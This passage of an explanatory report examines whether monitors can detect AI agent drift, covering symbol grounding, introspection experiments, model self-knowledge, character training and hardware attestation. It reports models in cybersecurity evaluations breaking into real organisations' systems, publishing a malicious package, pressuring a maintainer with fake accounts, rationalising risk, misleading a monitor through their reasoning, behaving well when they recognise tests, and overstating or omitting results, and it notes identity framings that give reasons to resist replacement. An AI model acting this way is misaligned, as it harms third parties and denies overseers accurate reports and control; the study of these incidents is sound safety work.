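Choosing a verdict at random would only divide the errors between the two runs, but a monitor can report a probability instead. By Bayes' rule,

odds of drift after reading σ = odds before × P(σ | drift) / P(σ | no drift)

If the record is equally likely with and without drift, the likelihood ratio is 1 and reading the record doesn't change the odds of drift. Suppose the retailer's audits have found that one in 1,000 successful deployments went to the wrong service. A monitor can then report a 0.1 percent risk, which may be accurate and good enough for routine work. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because a risk estimate doesn't require the monitor to be right about every run.

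But the figure of one in 1,000 came from audits that checked the actual addresses. If an intruder starts repointing aliases every week, the agent's records can look the same as before, and the monitor will still report 0.1 percent. Li and colleagues mention a similar problem in machine learning, where the right answers for given inputs can change even though the inputs look the same. They recommend regular audits with trusted labels for such tasks.

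A monitor can also decline to answer. Proposition 1 says that no monitor can answer yes or no correctly on every run, but it does not prevent the agent from recognising that the name "billing-live" could refer to more than one address and asking someone to confirm which is meant.

### Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before chemists could distinguish the two, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and sensations when they said "water". Yet Putnam argued that the man on Earth was referring to H₂O and his double to XYZ. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

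Li and colleagues treat goals the same way, so they count the repointed alias as drift. That is reasonable from the manager's point of view, since she cares which service changes.

The comparison with Twin Earth is imperfect. Each of Putnam's speakers grew up on his own planet, and neither is making a mistake. Repointing the alias is more like moving the Earth speaker to Twin Earth while he sleeps. When he wakes up and calls a lake of XYZ "water", many philosophers would say he is wrong, because his word still refers to the liquid he learned it from. Similarly, the agent's phrase "the billing service" may still refer to the service the manager meant, which supports the objection that the agent is only mistaken about an address. The proof also holds under that description, because the record still doesn't show whether the agent is changing the right service.

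### Symbol grounding

Putnam assumed that his speakers' words refer to something. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a computer's symbols could refer to anything without a person to interpret them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. People who decipher ancient languages manage something similar, but they already know another language and have experience of the world.

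In Harnad's proposed solution, a system would first form internal copies of what its senses deliver, such as the shapes that horses cast on the eye. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from everything it might confuse them with, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Such names could be combined to define others, so "zebra" might mean a horse with stripes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's argument was aimed only at AI that works by manipulating symbols, and that he was hopeful the problem could be solved.

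Even if grounding succeeds, it doesn't remove the limit in Proposition 1. A camera's images become part of the record, and a horse detector responds the same way to a real horse and to a replica that looks identical from the camera's position. The system could have the right meaning for "horse" and still be unable to tell the two apart.

### A claimed proof that grounding cannot be automated

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, makes the much stronger claim that no fixed algorithm can carry out grounding as a whole. Liu represents a language as a dictionary in which some symbols get their meaning directly from experience. A symbol is "groundable" if following its definitions eventually leads to at least one of these symbols. Each of the argument's four stages uses or builds on a sentence that means, in effect, "this sentence is not groundable".

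Liu argues that a system in the first stage, where no symbol gets its meaning from experience, cannot consistently determine which of its sentences are groundable. But under Liu's definition none of them are, and the system can prove this. The self-referential sentence is then both true and provable. Liu objects that a consistent system should not prove sentences that are meaningless by its own definitions. Proving them is not a contradiction, though it may be a reason to reject the definition of meaning.

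The second stage adds a finite set of symbols whose meanings come from experience. Liu's proof doesn't establish that the self-referential sentence is ungroundable. Liu argues that if it were groundable, the system would prove the sentence's negation and be inconsistent, but a sentence can be groundable and false. "Paris is in Spain" consists of meaningful words, and a system can consistently prove that it is false. The proof also assumes that a program can always determine where a chain of definitions leads, which is not true in general for an infinite vocabulary. Similarly, each step of a computation is easy to check, but determining whether the steps ever stop is the halting problem.

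Liu next argues, correctly, that a system cannot deduce a link to an experience it has not had. Nobody can deduce tomorrow's camera image from today's axioms, but a program can have a fixed rule for what to do with the image when it arrives. Liu also considers a rule that would link any ungrounded sentence to an existing experience, and objects that applying it to the self-referential sentence would make that sentence false. This is a change over time rather than a contradiction. Similarly, a program can correctly report "the log is empty" and then make the report false by writing it to the log.

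In the last stage, a separate "judgment system" decides when to ground new symbols. Liu defines its only input as the current state of the first system. Since neither system has a camera or a network connection, the two together cannot learn anything new about the world. The argument does not cover a fixed program that receives input from such sources, which is the case that matters for automation. The only part of Liu's conclusion that remains is that a system needs outside information, and Proposition 1 establishes when this is true without using Gödel's theorems.

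*An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025) argues for similar limits by treating grounding as data compression. It argues that most possible worlds are random, so no program can describe them briefly. The counting is sound, since fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. But a retailer's servers are far from random. The paper is also right that a program needs new information to find a better way to compress new data, but ordinary compression software gets this information from the data as it reads them, with no change to its code.

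### Models that mistook the internet for an exercise

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four incidents from that year in which several of its models had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error they did have access, so they had to judge whether the systems they could reach were part of the exercise. They broke into real organisations' systems.

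In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had come across real web domains and a registration page with bot protection, and briefly thought this "smells like the REAL internet". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it then rejected this conclusion because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' genuine security certificates, and because it took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for actors in the exercise.

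Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each reply the model had received, without the rest of the transcript. They judged that 79 percent of the replies probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. The gap is partly explained by the fact that the separate instances had not read the instruction that there was no internet. But the model should have stopped relying on that one mistaken instruction as it received hundreds of replies suggesting otherwise.

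An internal research model investigated the question more carefully, spending about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) testing whether the internet was real after its assigned target shut down. The certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly. The model decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, then broke into another organisation's system. Separate instances judged 66 percent of its evidence to be signs of a real system, while the model had originally judged 31 percent that way. The model later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

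The Claude Opus 4.7 incident closely resembles the alias example. The model attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, adding a domain registration record for a long-established business made almost no difference, and the model still accessed the company's systems about two-thirds of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model already knew the company was real, so only information about what it was authorised to do made a difference.

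In July, Anthropic called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable, because exercises often contain realistic details. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The later assessment is more convincing, because the models' records contained strong but not conclusive evidence that the internet they were using was real. Proposition 1 implies that they could not have ruled out a perfect replica, but nobody had reason to think that the designers of an exercise had built one with working email providers and payment companies.

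The model also didn't need to be certain that the target was real, because even a 5 percent chance of attacking strangers is a good reason to stop and ask. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5 percent. Asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 percent. In similar exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7 percent of the time.

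Mistaken belief doesn't fully explain this behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported a separate incident there in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

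Anthropic's incidents also show that outside information is not always better than a system's own record. The operators had told the models that there was no internet access, but they would have said the same if the network had been properly sealed, so the models could not use that statement to tell whether it was. They could largely tell from the network's replies, which contradicted what the operators had said.

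A second reader of the same record can be misled too. Anthropic tested a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. The monitor flagged nothing in the internal research model's transcript when it saw only the instructions, actions and replies, perhaps because these didn't show whether anyone had come to harm. That is closer to the ambiguity in Proposition 1.

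Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Such a test cannot show whether a model recognises simulations or would assume that any environment was simulated. Anthropic suspects that training may encourage this assumption, because many training environments are simulated.

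A model can also fail to act on information that is in its record. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

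## What language models know about themselves, and whether a trained character keeps them steady

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* expected self-reference to be the key to machine intelligence. Developers then built capable models without designing self-reference into them, apart from instructions that tell a model its name and role. The models learned to talk about themselves from the same training on text that taught them about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

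A model can therefore describe itself fluently by drawing on what people have written about AI, just as it can describe plate tectonics without access to the Earth's crust. Researchers testing whether a model can detect anything about its own state have to separate that detection from general knowledge, and since 2025 they have found several ways to do it.

### Noticing a planted thought

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what the text is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, in which Lindsey altered these numbers and asked the model whether it noticed. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then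 told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, and added the pattern to its activations in only some of the trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the model first said that it detected a thought, and only then mentioned the concept and named it correctly. A model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the most favourable injection layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything but mentioned a calm ocean in the same answer.

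With no false alarms, a report of tampering is strong evidence that it happened. Silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't. If the model misses 80 percent of injections, its silence only multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.8. The model also did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested in 2 of 50 trials that it had noticed the injection.

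In another experiment, closer to the manager's concern, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations from before the reply, the model called the word intentional. It was evidently using its earlier activations to answer, which is a real form of self-checking. An intruder could still defeat this check by altering both the output and the activations, much as an intruder can replace a weight file and edit the stored hash to match.

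In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment on two large open models, Qwen and Llama, using 821 concepts. There were no false alarms in 80 control trials across both models. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6 and 53.9 percent of injections and Llama between 4.3 and 31.7 percent, but neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 percent were "apple." Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, so they guess.

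Qwen's detection of injected thoughts is partly due to suggestibility. At one setting, an injection led it to say 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so suggestibility doesn't explain the whole effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models are monitoring their internal states. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some subject. Llama and Qwen models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as injected thoughts. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, the models couldn't tell these trials from real injections. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. That is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection,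 but it would matter less to the manager of the billing agent. She would want an alarm in both cases, since a planted instruction is at least as likely as an intruder who edits activations. Her problem would be that most injections raise no alarm, and that an alarm doesn't tell her what to repair.

Some evidence also suggests that models detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a Gemma model's detection of injections to two groups of internal features. The first group responds to injections and suppresses the second, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". Removing the direction in the activations that the model uses to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from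 0.3 to 39.9 percent just by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percent. Training a model to deny having thoughts seems to suppress true reports along with false ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also favours the explanation that a model monitors itself in a functional sense, processing information about its internal state and regulating how much of it to express before it answers.

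### Preferences that a model acts on before it can report them

Injecting a concept suddenly disturbs a model that is otherwise unchanged. But if someone fine-tunes the billing agent to favour a different goal, it may have nothing unusual to detect, because the altered weights now produce its normal activations.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied a case like this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional characters, such as choosing between washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly generated preferences about attributes such as noise and price. The training data showed only which product the character would choose, not the preferences themselves. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight the character gave to each attribute.

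The results are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. Smaller Qwen models given the same training learned to make the choices about as well, but never learned to describe their preferences accurately.

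So a model can learn to accurately report a preference that it could not have guessed. But for a period, the model acted reliably on preferences that it described wrongly. A retailer that fine-tunes its agent and then asks it what it cares about can't tell from the answer whether the agent is still in that period. Atkinson and colleagues could distinguish models that reported accurately from those that didn't by comparing which internal components each used for choosing and for reporting, but someone else performs that check on the model.

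### Which model is speaking?

A model usually knows its own name because its developer trained it to say the name or put the name in the system prompt. Similarly, Lindsey notes that a model can truthfully call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, without having inspected itself. It would give the same answer if it had a different design but the same training.

The answer can also come from another company's model. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and the new model may pick up the stronger model's identity along with its skills. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 prompts that hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures. A second model asked follow-up questions when the first answer was evasive. Depending on the model, the tested models directly claimed a false identity in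 zero to 82 percent of conversations, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate. Newer versions had much lower rates, with a drop from 61 to 11 percent between two versions of Kimi and from 74 to 14 percent between two versions of Qwen.

Those prompts were designed to mislead. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a simpler test in which four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name.

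Recognising one's own writing would be better evidence of identity than reciting a name. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 short and 100 longer texts, then asked every model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right about one time in ten, the rate expected from guessing. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7 percent of their answers, although these models had written only 40 percent of the texts. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

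Models have since become much better at this kind of task. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked models to identify the source of a single text without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, compared with 64 percent of texts by three models from before mid-2025. It also attributed nearly all the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, which fits reports that their developers had distilled Claude.

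GPT-5's mistake and Fable's score have the same cause. Developers collect most of a model's training text before the model exists, so that text includes plenty of writing by its predecessors but none of its own. A newly released model has therefore had less chance to learn about itself than about earlier models, and being better at recognising styles doesn't make up for the missing examples.

A model's certainty about the next word gives it another source of information about its own writing. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models are more certain when reading text they generated themselves than when reading another model's. The effect was strongest when the model had both written and read the text as the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train it to play. This measurable reaction is not the same as being able to report authorship correctly. Even perfect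 recognition would not tell the manager which of twenty running agents she was talking to, since all of them have the same weights and would recognise the same text.

### Predicting and reporting conduct

The manager cares more about what the agent does than what it is called. Researchers disagree about whether models have special knowledge of their own behaviour, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes results on both sides. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model's answers matched the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models gave.

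In a broader study, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often each of twelve models did things like lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Then they asked the models to predict those rates. The table shows the correlations between various predictions and the measured rates.

| Who was asked, and about what | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
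|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| The other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

The models' answers mostly reflected a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave. Putting "you" in the question biased the answers. When models had read only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger and newer models were not detectably better at identifying their own tendencies.

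Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to reconcile their result with that of Binder and colleagues. A model's reply to one prompt depends on a computation it can perform while answering. That computation doesn't include how often the model lies across hundreds of situations, so the model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact. Models trained on records of their own behaviour did learn some of these facts, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they used to act. Giving a model its own record without training helped a little, but a different model did better with the same record, so the manager may as well give the agent's logs to another reader.

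It should be easier for a model to report what it has just done than to predict what it will do, but models often omit things that reflect badly on them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to correct this by training a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer, on request, with a separate account of whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the original answer. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest.

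A model can only confess to what it recognises as a fault. If someone has repointed "billing-live" and the agent can't tell, it will honestly report that it updated the billing service.

The newest models still omit things they should report. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions. A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of the human method's improvement, and their write-ups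 overstated the results.

### Keeping to a goal over a long run

An agent that works from Monday to Thursday can drift from its goal without anyone tampering with it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to pressure towards competing goals. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the context grew longer, models became more likely to continue patterns of behaviour already in it, and this tendency correlated with drift. An agent that has spent two days on one kind of task may therefore continue with it partly because its context already contains that pattern.

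Those models and figures are now old. The length is also modest compared with a run that lasts for days, in which an agent fills its context many times. Older agents dealt with this by summarising their work and continuing from the summary. OpenAI says that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced a way for Codex to keep notes after the context fills up. If the manager told the agent on Monday that no customer's bill may change, such a note could preserve her instruction when a summary would have dropped it.

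Notes don't help an agent that has an instruction and fails to follow it. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, for example, a reminder about scope stopped the model far less often once three more turns had passed. An agent that fails in this way may need different training or a repeated reminder, while one that has lost the instruction needs better storage.

Training can greatly affect whether a model stays within its task. OpenAI built a test, based on an earlier security incident, to see whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

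### A character that holds the agent in place

If training can change conduct this much, a developer might train an agent to have a stable character that cares about keeping to its purpose. The agent would then keep to that purpose without needing an outside reference.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, is the most detailed attempt to specify such a character. It generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, though it includes a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic hopes that Claude will have a settled sense of identity that manipulation and hard questions do not easily disturb. But the constitution doesn't rely on character alone, because Anthropic thinks its training is imperfect and could produce a model with mistaken values that the model itself doesn't recognise. It therefore also asks Claude to accept outside correction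 and to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of several open models as they played many different roles, and found a direction in the activations that shows how close a model is to its usual Assistant character. Models stayed close to that character in coding conversations, but tended to move away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. Models that had moved further were more likely to behave harmfully or strangely. Keeping the activations within a normal range along this direction made the models steadier, including when users tried to talk them into a different role.

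That is good news for a coding agent, but the measurement covers only its manner and role. An agent can be a perfect example of a helpful assistant while it updates the refunds service by mistake, or while it continues a cancelled job because the manager's message never arrived.

The trained character also seems to support models' limited self-knowledge. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model trained only to predict text reported an injected thought in 42.3 percent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and it was strongest when the model spoke as the Assistant. When the researchers recast the conversation as a story or gave the speakers other names, the model began to make things up. An agent that has slipped out of character may therefore be unable to report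 the slip reliably.

A model with a trained character also needs some idea of what it is. It can identify with its weights, one conversation, a persona, or the whole series of models its developer has released. An agent that identifies with its weights has a reason to resist replacement, whereas one that identifies with the series can regard a successor as the next stage of itself. In experiments published in 2026, telling a model to adopt a different one of these identities changed its actions as much as giving it a different goal. Models also described their own nature differently depending on the assumptions of the person they were talking to, even when the conversation was about something else. A model's self-image therefore influences its behaviour, but other people can change that self-image with a few sentences.

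Another advantage for attackers is that they can often restart a conversation that went badly and try something else, and the model will have no record of the earlier attempt. If the model resists 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Overstreet's case for real identity

The programmer Kent Overstreet goes further than Anthropic. In *On the Equivalence of Systems That Process Turing-Complete Input*, he and ProofOfConcept, an AI system he built, argue that "genuine identity and grounding" would solve some safety problems better than behavioural conditioning, by which they mean training a model to produce approved responses. ProofOfConcept has a lasting memory, continuing relationships, and a description of itself in ordinary language that it keeps revising.

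Their argument starts from computability theory:

1. Ordinary language can describe any computation. Their example is a sentence that explains how to calculate π.
2. By Rice's theorem, there is no general method for finding out what a computation does without running it.
3. To understand a sentence is therefore to run the computation that it describes.
4. A system that understands talk of grief must then contain something that works as grief does, and a system that understands language in general must have goals and aversions of its own.

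If this is right, conditioning a model's responses leaves its underlying goals and aversions in place, and it would be better to help the model develop a coherent self.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because the theorem doesn't rule out understanding particular programs without running them. A reader can understand the instructions for calculating π even though nobody could produce all its digits. Step 4 also needs more than computability theory, since it assumes that a model of grief is itself a feeling if it has some of grief's effects.

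The proposal about safety could be correct even if this proof fails. An agent with a good memory of its commitments and an accurate picture of its situation might well behave better than one trained to avoid certain sentences. Researchers could test this by comparing the two kinds of agent on the same tasks. Overstreet and ProofOfConcept describe one agent, which can show that such a system is possible but not that it is safer.

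The kind of self they describe also conflicts with the manager's needs. In their account, a conscious system's personality changes with its experience, including "the real-time reshaping of priorities". That may be desirable in a companion, but if the billing agent reshapes its priorities and the manager has not agreed to the new ones, it has drifted, even if the change was authentic.

Their system depends on other people and on events it did not anticipate, and they say the self stops developing without input from the world. Like Li and colleagues, they therefore bring in something from outside, but for growth rather than comparison.

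### Behaving well and showing it

An agent may have a good and stable character and still be unable to prove it. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude that Claude's agreement with the document isn't strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude is trained on it. The agent's assurances to the manager aren't strong evidence of its character either, because a model that learned only what to say may give them just as readily as one that absorbed the intended values.

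She can still have good reason to trust the agent, because character training may have made good behaviour more common among models of this type. But her evidence for that would be the developer's tests and the model's past work for other customers, and she would have it before the agent said anything.

Tests have a similar weakness if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a badly motivated model would misbehave in half of all tests if it took them for real work, while a well-motivated one never would. Passing ten such tests would multiply by 2^10, or about 1,000, the odds that the model is well motivated. If the badly motivated model recognised every test and behaved well, passing would leave the odds unchanged.

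Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and found it much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to say it was being tested. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment in either direction. This conclusion covers only Apollo's own tests. OpenAI's figure of zero percent for exceeding the authorised target may well reflect a real improvement, but the model could also have scored zero because it recognised the exercise.

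A good character can still make an agent easier for other people to check. An agent that cares about the manager's purpose has no reason to hide its logs, and it can stop and ask her when it can't tell where "billing-live" points. The manager would then have evidence besides the agent's opinion of itself.

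## Proving to an outsider which model is running

To find out which program and weights her server is running, the manager needs evidence that an altered agent couldn't fake. Attestation gets this evidence from a chip holding a private signing key that no program on the server is supposed to be able to read.

### Attestation step by step

Suppose the retailer runs the billing agent on a server that it rents from a cloud company, using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). A tool on the manager's laptop acts as the verifier. The procedure has five steps:

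1. When the server starts, a small program built into the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. This program belongs to the root of trust, the component whose honesty every later check assumes. An intruder who controls the server's disk can't replace it, because it isn't on the disk.
2. Each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the agent's own software. The chip combines the hashes into a running total. Malicious software therefore leaves a trace before it executes its first instruction.
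3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, called a nonce. Without it, an intruder could record the chip's answer on Monday, alter the software, and replay the old answer on Thursday.
4. The chip signs the nonce and the total with its private key, so nobody without the key can forge the answer. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. This rules out an emulator, which doesn't have the key.
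5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, then compares the total with an expected value. A genuine chip also signs measurements of malicious software, so the manager needs this comparison to know that the server loaded the right software.

The running total in step 2 follows a simple rule. If R is the number the chip currently holds and m is the hash of the next piece of software, the chip replaces R with

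H(R ‖ m)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings together. Programs can ask the chip to add a measurement, but they can't set R to a value of their choice. Once the chip has recorded a piece of malware, the malware would need to find a further measurement that brings R back to the expected total. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly do this.

Self-hashing failed because an intruder who altered the program could also alter the check. Here each check runs before the software it covers, and an earlier stage has recorded the check's code. The verifier has to trust only the start of the chain.

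The expected value must come from a source the verifier trusts. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, refers to an open-source tool that computes the measurement a correct launch should produce. The retailer can build the agent's software from source, run such a tool and store the result. If the server's measurement matches, the server loaded this build, although a compiler like Thompson's could have added code to the build that isn't in the source.

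A correct answer to the nonce shows that some genuine chip replied recently, but that chip may not be in the machine working on the billing service. An intruder with an altered agent could forward the manager's challenge to an unaltered server and pass back its reply. To prevent this, the agent's software can create a new key pair when it starts and have the chip sign the public key along with the measurements. The manager then accepts only messages signed with the matching private key.

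These keys also help identify individual instances. Twenty agents running the same weights produce identical measurements, but each has its own key. If the software keeps the private key only in protected memory, someone who copies the agent's files to another server doesn't get the key.

A newly signed attestation may contain outdated information. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software that the machine loaded at launch. If the machine launches on Monday and an intruder exploits a bug on Tuesday to take over the running agent, the manager can still receive a new signature on Thursday for Monday's measurement.

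### Enclaves, weights and GPUs

The manager may also distrust the host, the company that controls the server. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary attestation of a server's start-up authenticates the platform's claims about its code and configuration, but not the computation. A malicious host could still substitute programs, tamper with their inputs or forge their outputs.

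A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine in this way. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and signs a measurement of what the virtual machine loaded. A program may be unable to detect a hypervisor's interference, but an enclave limits what the hypervisor can read or change. The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine.

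Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover GPUs too. According to the Blackwell benchmark, in NVIDIA's design the GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts its links to the main processor and to other GPUs. The verifier checks one signed report about the virtual machine and another about the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both reports pass.

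According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's design for protecting the GPU inherits the security assumptions of the main processor's enclave, and the protected virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes that the host, which attaches the GPU, may be an adversary. The virtual machine therefore has to obtain signed evidence of the GPU's configuration before relying on the GPU.

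A launch measurement doesn't automatically identify the weights, because it covers the software, which usually loads the weights later from a file. The measured software therefore has to hash that file and add the hash to the evidence. A developer can publish the hash while keeping the weights secret. The manager could then check that her agent uses the same weights that outside testers examined, without needing a copy of them.

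The evidence also needs to cover the system prompt, the settings and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model). If it covers only the main weight file, an operator can change the agent's behaviour with an adapter and still pass the check.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the first two can expose the attestation keys of SGX, its older enclave technology. TEE.fail also works against the newer TDX and SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek quotes its discoverers as saying that it also breaks GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's design relies on the virtual machines that TDX and SEV-SNP protect.

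Someone who steals an attestation key can sign a false report about what software any server is running. The manager's tool would accept the report because it would find a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected total.

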